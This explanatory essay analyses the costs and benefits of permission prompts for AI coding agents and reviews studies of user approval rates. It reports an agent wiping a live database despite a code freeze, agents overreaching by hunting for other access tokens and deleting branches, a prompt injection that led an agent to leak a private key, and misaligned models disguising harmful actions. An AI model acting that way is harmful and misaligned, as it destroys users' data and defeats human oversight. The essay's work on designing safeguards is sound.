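# Permission prompts for AI agents: when asking the user is worth the cost

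## What a permission prompt is and what it guards against

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a shell that runs commands, an editor that changes files, or a client that queries a database. Because these programs act on real files and services, most products that run agents on a user's computer can stop before an action and show a permission prompt, which is a request for the user to allow or refuse the action. Anthropic and OpenAI publish detailed documentation for the prompts in their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex.

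A permission prompt interrupts the user to give them a chance to stop a mistake. How worthwhile the interruption is depends on what the agent is about to access or change, what could go wrong, and whether the user would notice.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. For example, Claude is a model, and Claude Code is the harness Anthropic built to give it file access, a shell, permission checks and the agent loop.

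In an example session from Anthropic's documentation, a user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", and the harness sends this to the model with a description of the available tools. The model returns a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, to run `npm test` in the shell. The harness runs the command and sends back the output, which shows three failures. The model then calls tools to read two files, and after that to edit one of them and rerun the tests, which now pass. Its closing message contains no tool call, which ends the loop after four turns. A bigger job, such as restructuring a login module, can take dozens of tool calls. The loop continues until the model stops calling tools, unless the user has set a cap on turns or spending.

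The permission check sits between the model's request and the harness's execution of it, when nothing has happened yet. Claude Code puts each call through a fixed series of steps, which Anthropic lists in order:

1. Hooks, small programs that the user has installed for the purpose, can refuse the call.
2. A matching deny rule blocks it.
3. A matching ask rule sends it to the user.
4. The session's permission mode, a general setting, may approve it.
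5. A matching allow rule approves it, and so does the harness's own list of harmless reads.
6. Whatever remains goes to the user as a prompt.

Many calls therefore run without a prompt. These normally include file reads inside the project folder and shell commands that only read, such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep`.

For the test run above, Anthropic shows a box with the title "Bash command" (Bash is a widely used shell), the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can refuse, approve the command once, approve it and not be asked again about commands of this kind, or approve it and switch to an automated reviewer. For a shell command, choosing not to be asked again adds a rule to a settings file, and the rule applies in every later session in the same code repository. For a file edit, that choice lasts only until the session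 ends.

A refusal blocks the command, but the model may keep working on the task. If the user adds a comment to the "no", the harness passes it to the model as the reason and the work continues. In the main conversation, a "no" without a comment stops the turn. When a rule blocks the call, the model gets a rejection message as the tool's result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot continue.

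All of this happens in the harness, outside the model. Instructions in the conversation influence what the model tries to do, but they do not change what the harness will run. A Japanese trade-press article, @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, describes an example. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building a product with the agent of the online development service Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing could be changed, and told the agent so eleven times in plain language. The agent concluded that recreating the database tables was the cleanest fix and wiped the live product's database, destroying more than 1,200 records. A permission prompt before that command would have blocked it until Lemkin answered, regardless of what the model had concluded.

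### The arrangements a user can choose

With a prompt for each action, the agent can read freely but needs the user's approval for most edits, shell commands and network requests. An allow rule lets a class of actions, such as every command that begins with `npm test`, run without a prompt. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a running program can reach, so the agent can work inside those limits without asking. An automated reviewer is a second model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. Bypass mode runs the agent with almost no prompts.

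The two products have their own names for these.

| Arrangement | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for each action | Manual mode | approval policy `untrusted` |
| Allow rule | allow rule, from a prompt or a settings file | rule for a command prefix |
| Sandbox | Bash sandbox | sandbox mode `workspace-write` |
| Automated reviewer | auto mode | `auto_review` |
| Bypass mode | `bypassPermissions` | `danger-full-access` with approval policy `never` |

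The match is rough. Codex's `untrusted` policy, for example, lets a set of known-safe commands through.

Users can also combine the arrangements, which changes what a prompt means. OpenAI's *Sandbox* treats the sandbox and the approval policy as separate controls. The sandbox sets the technical boundary, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing it. In the preset that OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends for folders under version control (software that keeps earlier versions of files), Codex edits files and runs commands in the working folder without asking, and prompts the user when a command needs the network or an edit falls outside the folder. A prompt under that preset therefore means that Codex is asking to act outside the sandbox, while a prompt in Claude Code's Manual mode may mean only that the agent is about to rerun the tests.

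Most Claude Code sessions no longer start in a mode that relies on prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, and its current documentation says recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan. GitHub Copilot's assisted mode, in which a model approves clearly safe actions and leaves the rest to the user, became generally available on 26 October, as Thomas reports in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*. Many Claude Code users had already reduced prompts themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends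 bypass mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, and Manual mode for sensitive work. A quarter is a large share for a setting with such a narrow purpose, although the figure doesn't separate out sessions that ran in a container.

### Four sources of harm

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might do damage that nobody asked for. The person answering the permission prompt needs different knowledge for each one.

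One is overreach, which the post calls overeager behaviour. The agent understands the goal and honestly pursues it, but takes a step the user would not have approved. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began to search configuration files for other access tokens, which may have been issued for a different purpose. Overreach is hard to spot because each step looks like sensible problem-solving. A prompt helps here because it shows the step to the one person who knows what they meant to authorise.

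An agent can also make an honest mistake about what a resource is or who depends on it. For example, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent searches the queue of a shared computing cluster, picks the job whose name looks closest, and tries to delete it, though it may belong to a colleague. A prompt would show the job's name, which helps mainly if the user remembers the right one.

The third source is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file, a web page or a message, and the model follows them when it reads them. @IT cites a report by the security company Kaspersky in which an agent running on OpenClaw read an e-mail with hidden instructions and sent a private key to an outside party. Harnesses allow most reads without a permission prompt, so prompts seldom keep the planted text from the model. A prompt can still catch the action that follows, because a user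 who only asked for help with e-mail has good reason to question a request to send out a private key.

Last, a model might pursue a goal of its own, which researchers call misalignment. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment. A prompt by itself is probably a weak defence against such a model, since a model hiding its goal would have reason to choose actions that look routine.

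Anthropic blocks the action in all four cases, and a permission prompt works at the same point, since the user can refuse a bad command without working out what caused it. The company tuned its automated reviewer to catch overreach and honest mistakes because it had specific examples of those failures. Its log includes an agent that deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster, and one that tried to change the structure of a production database. The log shows that these failures happen when the company's own engineers use agents, but it gives no rate, so we can't tell from it how often a prompt would have a bad command to stop.

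### Two cases

The stakes vary at least as much as the causes. Anthropic graded real sessions on a harm scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file, a fully reversible action inside the local workspace, scores 0. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and a leak of a company's entire source code scores 10. Of two invented cases, one falls near 0 and the other near 7.

In case A, an analyst wants to know which weather stations in a public dataset have the most gaps. She has loaded the data into a disposable clone, a copy that she can delete and recreate from its source at almost no cost. The agent explores it with queries that only read. A typical tool call looks like this:

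`psql weather -c "SELECT station, count(*) FROM readings WHERE temp IS NULL GROUP BY station"`

Here `psql` is a command-line client for the PostgreSQL database, and the quoted text is a query that counts missing temperatures by station. The agent may send thirty or forty slight variations of this query in an afternoon.

In case B, a shop's manager asks an agent to clean up duplicate rows in the customer database. The database is live, so the shop's website reads and writes it while the agent works. The agent decides that two rows with the same e-mail address are the same customer, and that the newer row should stay:

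`psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "DELETE FROM customers a USING customers b WHERE a.email = b.email AND a.id < b.id"`

This deletes every row that has the same address as a higher-numbered row. It will do what the manager wants if the agent's assumption holds. It will also delete one member of a married couple who share an address, and perhaps the row that ten years of orders belong to.

Several of the sources of harm Anthropic lists could apply in case B. The agent may have mistaken the live database for a test copy, because `$DATABASE_URL` is a placeholder for an address stored elsewhere. If the database blocks the deletion because orders still refer to the old rows, an overreaching agent might remove the safeguard and try again. Customers typed some of the text in those rows, so one of them could have planted an instruction there. Case A also carries this last risk if strangers wrote any of the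 text in the public dataset.

In Manual mode, Claude Code would probably show a prompt in both cases, because the read-only commands that Anthropic names don't include a database client. That makes sense, since the same client can read a table or destroy it. The two prompts would look much alike, with the same title, a one-line description, a command that starts with `psql`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user has to decide whether to allow a count of missing temperatures in case A and a deletion in case B. The deletion command doesn't show how many rows it would delete or whether a backup exists. If the agent had put the deletion into a script first, the prompt might show only `python dedupe.py`.

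An allow rule could remove the prompt in both cases. Suppose the analyst in case A grows tired of the prompts and adds a rule allowing every command that begins with `psql`. If somebody later does the work of case B in the same repository, the agent can run the deletion without asking.

Codex would divide the cases differently. If the database in case A were a file in the working folder, queries would run inside the sandbox under the recommended preset without a prompt. The live database in case B is most likely on another machine, so Codex would ask the user to approve network access, which is slightly different from approving the deletion of the rows. If the agent used a database connector instead of the shell, OpenAI's rules would require approval for any call the connector marks as destructive.

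To give an informed answer in case B, the manager would have to count the matching rows and read some of them, which might take several minutes. She can also press yes without checking, and the harness will run the same command.

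## When a prompt is worth its cost

The analyst in case A and the manager in case B can answer their prompts equally fast, but a "no" from the manager could save far more. To find out when a prompt is worth showing, we can express its savings and costs in dollars and subtract the costs from the savings.

### The value of one prompt

Suppose an agent is about to run an action that has probability p of being harmful, meaning that the user would refuse it after reading and understanding it. Let L be the loss if a harmful action runs. Without a prompt, the expected loss is p·L. With a prompt, the user refuses a harmful action with probability d, so the expected loss is p·(1 − d)·L. The prompt therefore reduces the expected loss by p·d·L.

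Several costs come off this saving. Users sometimes refuse a harmless action, and then the agent takes a clumsier route or stops until somebody sorts out the misunderstanding. If f is the chance that the user refuses a harmless action and V is the value lost when that happens, the expected cost is (1 − p)·f·V, because 1 − p is the chance that the action is harmless. The prompt itself costs c, which covers reading and answering it, getting back into other work, and the agent's wait. There is also h, the damage that one more prompt does to the user's attention to later ones. Together:

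net value of a prompt = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·V − c − h

The term with f is usually small. Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Some of those refusals stop harmful actions, so f can't be much above 3% on average. If a needless refusal wastes $5, the term comes to 15 cents at most. The size of h is harder to express in dollars. Ignoring f and h flatters the prompt, since both can only lower its value. What remains is positive when p is above a break-even probability:

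p* = c / (d·L)

### The two cases in figures

Let c be $0.50, the cost of 20 seconds of a person's time at $90 an hour. This figure and the losses below are assumptions. The two values of d come from an Anthropic experiment in which paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands overall and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

In case A, let L be $0.10, the cost of recreating the clone. A prompt can then save at most ten cents, and only if the action is certain to be harmful and the analyst is certain to refuse it. The prompt costs fifty cents of her time, so it isn't worth showing for any values of p and d. Over an afternoon of forty queries, she would spend about 13 minutes, or $20, on prompts. Even if she took only five seconds to read each one, it would cost 12.5 cents, more than it could save.

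In case B, let L be $20,000 for lost orders, refunds and staff time. Then p* is about 1 in 5,400 at d = 0.136, and 1 in 2,000 at d = 0.05. So even if the manager is badly distracted, the prompt is worth its cost if at least one such deletion in 2,000 would be harmful. In a table of several thousand customers, some couples will share an e-mail address, so the real p for this command is probably closer to one in two.

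The same formula covers losses in between:

| Loss if a harmful action runs | p* at d = 0.136 | p* at d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | never pays | never pays |
| $20 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 100 |
| $20,000 | 1 in 5,400 | 1 in 2,000 |

The table holds c fixed, although c and d tend to rise together. If the manager spends five minutes checking the matching rows, c rises to $7.50, and d might rise to 0.8. With a cautious p of 1 in 100, the prompt is then worth $160 − $7.50 = $152.50, much more than the $27.20 − $0.50 = $26.70 it is worth with a twenty-second glance. The harness controls only whether the prompt appears, and the user decides how long to check.

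With fixed figures, the formula favors prompting for every action in a class or for none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches the same result with a simple model: it is best to review every action if the expected harm from one unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise to review none. Reviewing only some actions can be better when errors build on each other, as when an agent misreads a column in its third query and relies on the mistake in the next thirty. In one illustration, the expected harm is a third of the review cost, and reviewing about a fifth of the actions gives the lowest total cost. The model is conceptual and its parameters don't come from data, but it is a reason for the analyst to check some of the agent's work. She can do that after the queries have run, since nothing in the clone needs protecting beforehand.

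### Horvitz's thresholds

This reasoning predates language-model agents. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that worked inside the Outlook mail program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted this, or do nothing.

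Horvitz started with the choice between acting and not acting. He gave a utility, a number between 0 and 1, to each of the four combinations of whether the system acts and whether the user wants it to. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two utilities, weighted by the probability that the user wants the action. If we plot both expected utilities against that probability, we get two straight lines that cross at a threshold. The system should act only when the probability is above that threshold.

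Asking adds a third line. It's usually better to ask about an unwanted action than to take it, and worse to ask about a wanted action than simply to do it. The line for asking is therefore flatter than the line for acting, and there can be a middle range where asking is best. Here is an example with invented utilities:

| | User wants the action | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
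| Ask | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

With these numbers, the system should do nothing below a probability of 25%, ask between 25% and 79%, and act above 79%. If it couldn't ask, it should act above 54% and do nothing below that.

The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task. Lowering the utility of an unwanted action in the table from 0.2 to 0 raises the upper threshold from 79% to 83%, so the system asks in some cases where it would otherwise have acted. He also let users set the two thresholds directly, without stating utilities, and noted that their choice implies utilities anyway. Similarly, a user who sets an allow rule for every `npm test` command has in effect judged that prompts for that whole class of commands do more harm than good.

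In *CATWAY* (2026), a robot can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. In the paper's example, asking about a clear instruction costs 1 unit, and executing an unsafe instruction costs 18 units more than asking about it. If an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the robot should execute it only when the chance that it's unsafe is below 1 in 19. In case B, the loss is 40,000 times the cost of the prompt, so even a very small p justifies asking.

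Horvitz's framework has no separate term for a user who answers wrongly. LookOut didn't need one, because people know whether they want to see their calendar. A user at a permission prompt may not know what the command will do, so the formula for permission prompts needs the term d.

### Comparison with the next-best safeguard

The break-even probability compares prompting with having no protection. In practice, another safeguard could usually protect the data, so a prompt should get credit only for the additional harm it prevents. *CASEL* (2026) describes a controller that compares the alternatives before each tool call. It picks one of six options: run the call directly, verify it first, run it in a sandbox, ask the user to clarify the task, ask for approval, or give up the action. To choose, it weighs the risk remaining under each option against the computation required and the burden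 on the user.

A prompt catches few additional dangerous commands when an automated reviewer is already running. In the experiment behind d = 0.136, Anthropic's reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It let 116 through, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Adding a prompt would therefore raise detection by about 0.6 percentage points, and p* in case B would rise from 1 in 5,400 to about 1 in 230. This is a rough inference, because Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the reviewer's and didn't have anybody work with both. The prompt may still be worthwhile in case B, where p is high, which fits Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing high-stakes production changes by hand.

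A backup reduces L instead. Suppose the manager takes a snapshot of the database before the deletion, at a cost of $5 in time, and this cuts the loss from $20,000 to $200, the cost of restoring the data and re-entering the day's orders. At p = 1 in 100, the snapshot is worth $198 − $5 = $193, compared with $26.70 for a prompt that she answers at a glance. The snapshot is worth more because it works even if she notices nothing until the next morning. With the snapshot in place, a glance at the prompt saves 27 cents on average but costs 50 cents, so the prompt is no longer worth its cost at this p.

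In case A, the analyst can do something even simpler and give the agent read-only credentials once. Its queries then can't change anything, whether or not they run on a clone. It makes sense to put the easy safeguards in place first and then calculate the value of prompts using the remaining p and L.

### What an interruption costs

The twenty-second figure fits a user who is watching the terminal and sees a one-line command, but it can be far too low for someone who has turned to other work.

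In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007), Shamsi Iqbal and Eric Horvitz studied what people do after a notification. They logged the window switches and the e-mail and chat alerts of 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks, 2,267 hours in all. After an e-mail alert, people spent an average of 9 minutes and 33 seconds on the message and whatever else they opened before going back to a suspended application. Those who had responded to the alert at once then took an average of another 16 minutes and 33 seconds to get properly back into the task. For chat alerts, the two averages were 8 minutes and about 11 minutes. After 27% of alerts, people left the window they had been working in untouched for more than two hours.

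Assuming that a permission prompt takes up the same 26 minutes as an e-mail alert would make c about $39 and p* in case B roughly 1 in 70. I would treat that as an upper limit for an ordinary interruption, because people did useful things during part of those minutes and an inbox offers more distractions than a yes/no question. The study was also observational, so some people may have switched because they were ready for a break anyway.

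Gloria Mark (2008), in *The Challenges of Multitasking*, gives the well-known figure of 23 minutes and 15 seconds as the average time before people resume an interrupted task. In an interview with Gallup, *Too Many Interruptions at Work?*, she explains that people worked on about two other things before returning to the task. The figure therefore measures time away from the task, not 23 minutes of lost concentration.

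An experiment suggests that interruptions may increase stress without adding to working time. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, most of them German students, answered batches of office e-mail. During some batches, a "supervisor" kept phoning or messaging them with questions. Excluding the time spent on those questions, people took about 20 minutes to finish an interrupted batch and about 23 to finish an uninterrupted one. When interrupted, they made no more errors but wrote somewhat shorter messages. Their stress rose from about 7 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and their frustration and effort also rose. Questions on the topic of the e-mails disrupted the work as much as questions about the company party.

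For permission prompts, this means that c includes a part that timing the user won't measure. It also gives little reason to think a prompt is harmless because it concerns the user's own project. But answering routine e-mail for twenty minutes is much lighter work than tracing a fault through unfamiliar code. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites work by Meyer and colleagues in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture and security tasks. At $90 an hour, an hour's recovery costs $90, or 180 times the c in the table.

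The worst case for the user is probably a series of prompts at short intervals. *Stop asking me* (2026), a blog post by a Claude Code user, describes a production release during which the agent asked for the fourteenth time whether it could run a command that reads logs. After each approval, the user had barely got back into the work when the next prompt arrived. By then, the project's settings file had collected 226 permissions, each from an earlier interruption.

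### Waiting agents and stalled runs

Prompts also burden users when none is on the screen. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company about the minutes they spend waiting for an agent to finish. Ten often watched the agent to catch errors, and mostly felt that the time was wasted. Eleven switched to other work, which tended to absorb them for longer than they had intended. A user can't settle into another task if the agent may finish, stall or ask for something at any moment, so they end up dividing their attention between the two. Removing half the prompts may not help much, because the user still has to stay within reach for the other half.

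Watching the agent occasionally helped. One participant saw that it was looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. A permission prompt might not have revealed that mistake.

When several agents share one user, the cost of a prompt depends on the other prompts waiting. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this situation and count three costs separately: the interruption when a question appears, the person's time to answer it, and the delay to the task in every period until it's complete. They prove that no rule based on each task alone gives the best result, because a question from one agent can hold up a more urgent question from another. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three standard rules for deciding when to ask.

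Their agents ask for missing information and can often continue with other parts of the task while they wait, which an agent stopped at a permission prompt generally can't. But permission prompts queue in the same way. If a manager spends five minutes reviewing a deletion while three other agents wait for her, those agents lose up to fifteen minutes of working time between them. The delay matters only if somebody needs the results soon.

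Prompts cause the longest delays in unattended runs. *Running auto mode in production* (Molly Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic customer report, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m., and in the morning the engineer found three pull requests (proposed sets of code changes, ready for review). A single permission prompt at 10:20 could have stopped the work until morning. If we value the night's work at $200, then c = $200, and at d = 0.136 a prompt can be worth its cost only if it guards against a loss of more than about $1,470. For the deletion in case B, p* becomes about 1 in 14. That prompt could still be worth its cost, but starting the agent overnight on a copy would cost far less.

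Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. At the software company Gusto, work across several code repositories used to stall on requests for folder access but no longer does. These accounts show that stalls happen and that users dislike them. Anthropic chose the customers, so we can't infer from their accounts how much a typical user loses to prompts.

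Anthropic's one figure for the overall effect is that, among Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted auto mode, auto mode users "ship about 25% more PRs". A serious weakness is that Anthropic reports no adjustment for who these users are. Developers who choose auto mode may already use agents more heavily, or have work that suits long runs, and would then probably produce more pull requests under any setting. The count also doesn't measure the size or quality of the pull requests.

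The size of the increase is another reason for caution. To raise output by 25% through saved time alone, auto mode would have to free a fifth of the working day, or 96 minutes of an eight-hour day. At twenty seconds per prompt, that's 288 prompts a day. Anthropic writes of dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, so 288 is possible for some users but high. Either prompts take up far more than twenty seconds each, which the research on interruptions makes plausible, or part of the 25% comes from the kind of people who switched. We can't separate the two effects using the published figure. Comparing the same users before and after Anthropic changed the default in August would help, and assigning the setting at random would be better still.

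Developers' own impressions can't settle the question either. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes a controlled experiment by Becker and colleagues in which developers believed the coding tool Cursor had cut their time by 20% when it had increased it by 19%. The agents were much less capable than today's, so the slowdown itself is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement still matters here. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), about as many developers said AI tools had reduced their context switching as said the tools had increased it, while logs showed a slight rise in window switching among AI users. People apparently judge interruptions poorly, sometimes overestimating them and sometimes underestimating them.

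### When p and L are unknown

Nobody knows p or L for a particular command, so the formula has to use estimates. *CASEL* treats the true chance of failure and the true consequence as unobserved, and its controller works with estimates of both.

But we can decide without knowing the exact values. In case A, the prompt isn't worth its cost at any p, and even with a perfect reader, L would have to be more than five times the assumed ten cents to make it worthwhile. In case B, p* would still be only 1 in 540 if we had overestimated L tenfold, so the manager should look at the deletion whether p is 2% or 40%.

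For losses of a few hundred dollars, the estimates do matter. Suppose an agent wants to change the configuration of a test server that five colleagues use, and a mistake would cost them $300 in lost time. At d = 0.136, p* is 1 in 82. The agent's error rate could easily be above or below that, and I don't think we can decide the case by arithmetic without a record of how often this agent gets such changes wrong. It's more useful to reduce L by saving the old configuration first.

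The ten-cent figure in case A is questionable because it assumes that the database is a clone. Suppose the analyst lets the agent write to it, one write in ten would be harmful on a live database, and each harmful write there would cost $20,000. With d = 0.136, prompting on each write is worth the cost if the chance that she has connected the agent to the live database is above 1 in 540. Most people would probably put the chance of a wrong connection string higher than that. One prompt at the start, asking her to confirm the database address, would remove this doubt for the whole session.

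Losses so large that averages mislead are harder to handle. The $20,000 in case B may stand for a small chance that the shop has to close, and its owner may reasonably refuse that risk even when the expected value looks acceptable. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives interruption, questioning, wrong execution and privacy their own cost terms, but handles severe losses with a separate limit: the probability of a loss above some threshold must stay below a level fixed in advance. A prompt does little to meet such a limit. At p = 1 in 100 and d = 0.136, it lowers the chance of the disaster only from 1% to 0.86%. If 1% was intolerable, 0.86% will be too, and the owner needs a safeguard that doesn't rely on somebody noticing the problem.

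### When other people bear the loss

Up to this point L has included everybody's losses. The person who answers the prompt, or turns prompts off, may count only their own.

Suppose the manager bears $500 of the $20,000 in case B, in the form of a bad week, and the shop's owner and customers bear the rest. At d = 0.136, p* is 1 in 136 for her alone and 1 in 5,400 for everyone together. When p lies between these values, the prompt is worth having overall, but she is better off without it because she bears all of c and receives a fortieth of the saving. If she is rushed, she may also read less carefully than the owner would want, which lowers d.

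Users seem to consider some harm to others when deciding which actions need their approval. An engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but approves each action himself when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve e-mails and Slack messages to other people. *Stop asking me* describes a setup that allows nearly every shell command but requires approval to send Slack messages, partly because they represent the author in public and can't be withdrawn.

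All three protect actions taken in the user's name, where a mistake would embarrass the user. They are weaker evidence about harm that the user never hears of, such as a stranger's missing order history or a colleague's cancelled job on a shared cluster. The user is also less able to recognise such harm in a prompt, because only the colleague knows what the job was for. An employer that bears these losses can make the decision instead of the user. Claude Code lets administrators fix the permission mode for a whole organisation, and the shop's owner could give the agent an account that cannot delete customers.

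## How often users catch a dangerous action

In the formula, d is a hit rate, the share of harmful actions that users catch. An approval rate is the share of all prompts that users approve, whether or not the action is harmful. A company can calculate its approval rate from its logs, but to calculate d, someone has to identify which actions were harmful.

### What an approval rate can show

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

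They may well do so, but the approval rate can't show it. If 3% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer also approves 97%. In the formula's notation, users refuse a share p·d + (1 − p)·f of all prompts, and many combinations of p, d and f come to 3%. Here are three, for 1,000 prompts:

| Harmful actions | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Approval rate | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
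| 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| 200 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 15% |
| 5 | 0 | 30 | 97% | 0% |

Refusals fell from 7% of prompts in March to 3% in August. Users may have read the prompts less, newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the users who refused most often may have moved to other settings. Anthropic gives no breakdown that would separate these explanations.

The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users don't approve everything Claude puts in front of them. But a user can reject a plan just because she prefers a different design, so plans probably deserve rejection more often than commands do. The gap between 39% for plans and 3% for commands may therefore reflect differences in the requests as much as differences in the attention users give them.

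### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

Researchers can measure d directly by planting an action they know to be dangerous and counting how many people refuse it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

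Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused, and the calculations above use this rate. The margin of error is about two percentage points either way. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

The 13.6% figure may not apply to ordinary users, despite its small margin of error, because the testers had no real stakes. A tester who approved a command that deleted a folder would lose none of their own work, and one who realised this had little reason to stop and read. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, reports that how closely people monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or short of time they are. A paid session in someone else's test environment probably feels about as safe as agent work can. Some testers may have been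 more careful because they knew they were being evaluated, though they didn't know that their answers to prompts mattered.

The testers were also working with unfamiliar code, so they had to guess from the names what a developer would know about her own project, such as which folder holds the only copy of her work. Anthropic calls the commands clearly dangerous but gives no examples, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was.

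The early figure of 17% and the late figure of 5% come from different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the length of each session or the point at which the command appeared. Testers who click quickly may have got through more prompts, so the late group may have contained more hasty readers from the start. Attention may also have fallen as testers saw more prompts, but this comparison can't show how much of the difference that explains.

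Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and a low score for human reviewers supported that decision. The announcement doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3% of those, the 13.6% would mean that they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones to some degree, but if they refused 13%, it would mean that they hardly could.

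Most of these limits suggest that a developer guarding her own production database would do better than 13.6%, though nobody has measured by how much. Anthropic's earlier post supports this. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for users who review every action carefully. It had also collected 52 cases of real overreach by Claude, some from sessions in which an employee had refused the action.

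### A simulated day with 18 actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a much higher catch rate among people who don't work in software. In August 2026, 113 adults in the United States supervised an assistant through one scripted day of e-mail, a trip to the airport and evening planning. The study took about 11 minutes. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. All participants saw the same short, plain-language descriptions of the actions.

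Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants allowed or denied every action. In the second, an automated reviewer let eight actions through and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. In the third, participants first set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule could allow such actions, forbid them, or have the assistant ask every time.

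| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated reviewer, then prompts | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setup |

Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group, so participants weren't refusing actions at random. After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than prompts for every action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). The difference between standing rules and the automated reviewer was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

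Standing rules did badly mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 rules (81.4%) to "ask", which only postponed the decision until the prompt appeared. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, 133 ran because the participant approved them at a prompt, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked all the overreach and none of the necessary work, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". That may have seemed sensible to them because they set the rule without knowing what the assistant would try to do.

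The next table gives the share of participants who approved each overreaching action when they saw a prompt for it:

| Overreaching action | Prompt for every action | Automated reviewer, then prompts | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
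| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The last column covers only participants whose rule was "ask". Those who felt strongly enough to forbid a kind of action never saw the prompt, which pushes the approval rate up. That can't fully explain the difference. Even if we count automatic blocks as refusals, 60% of overreach ran under standing rules, compared with 40% when participants decided on every action. We can't tell from Yan's data why participants with standing rules approved more. They felt about as much in control as the other participants.

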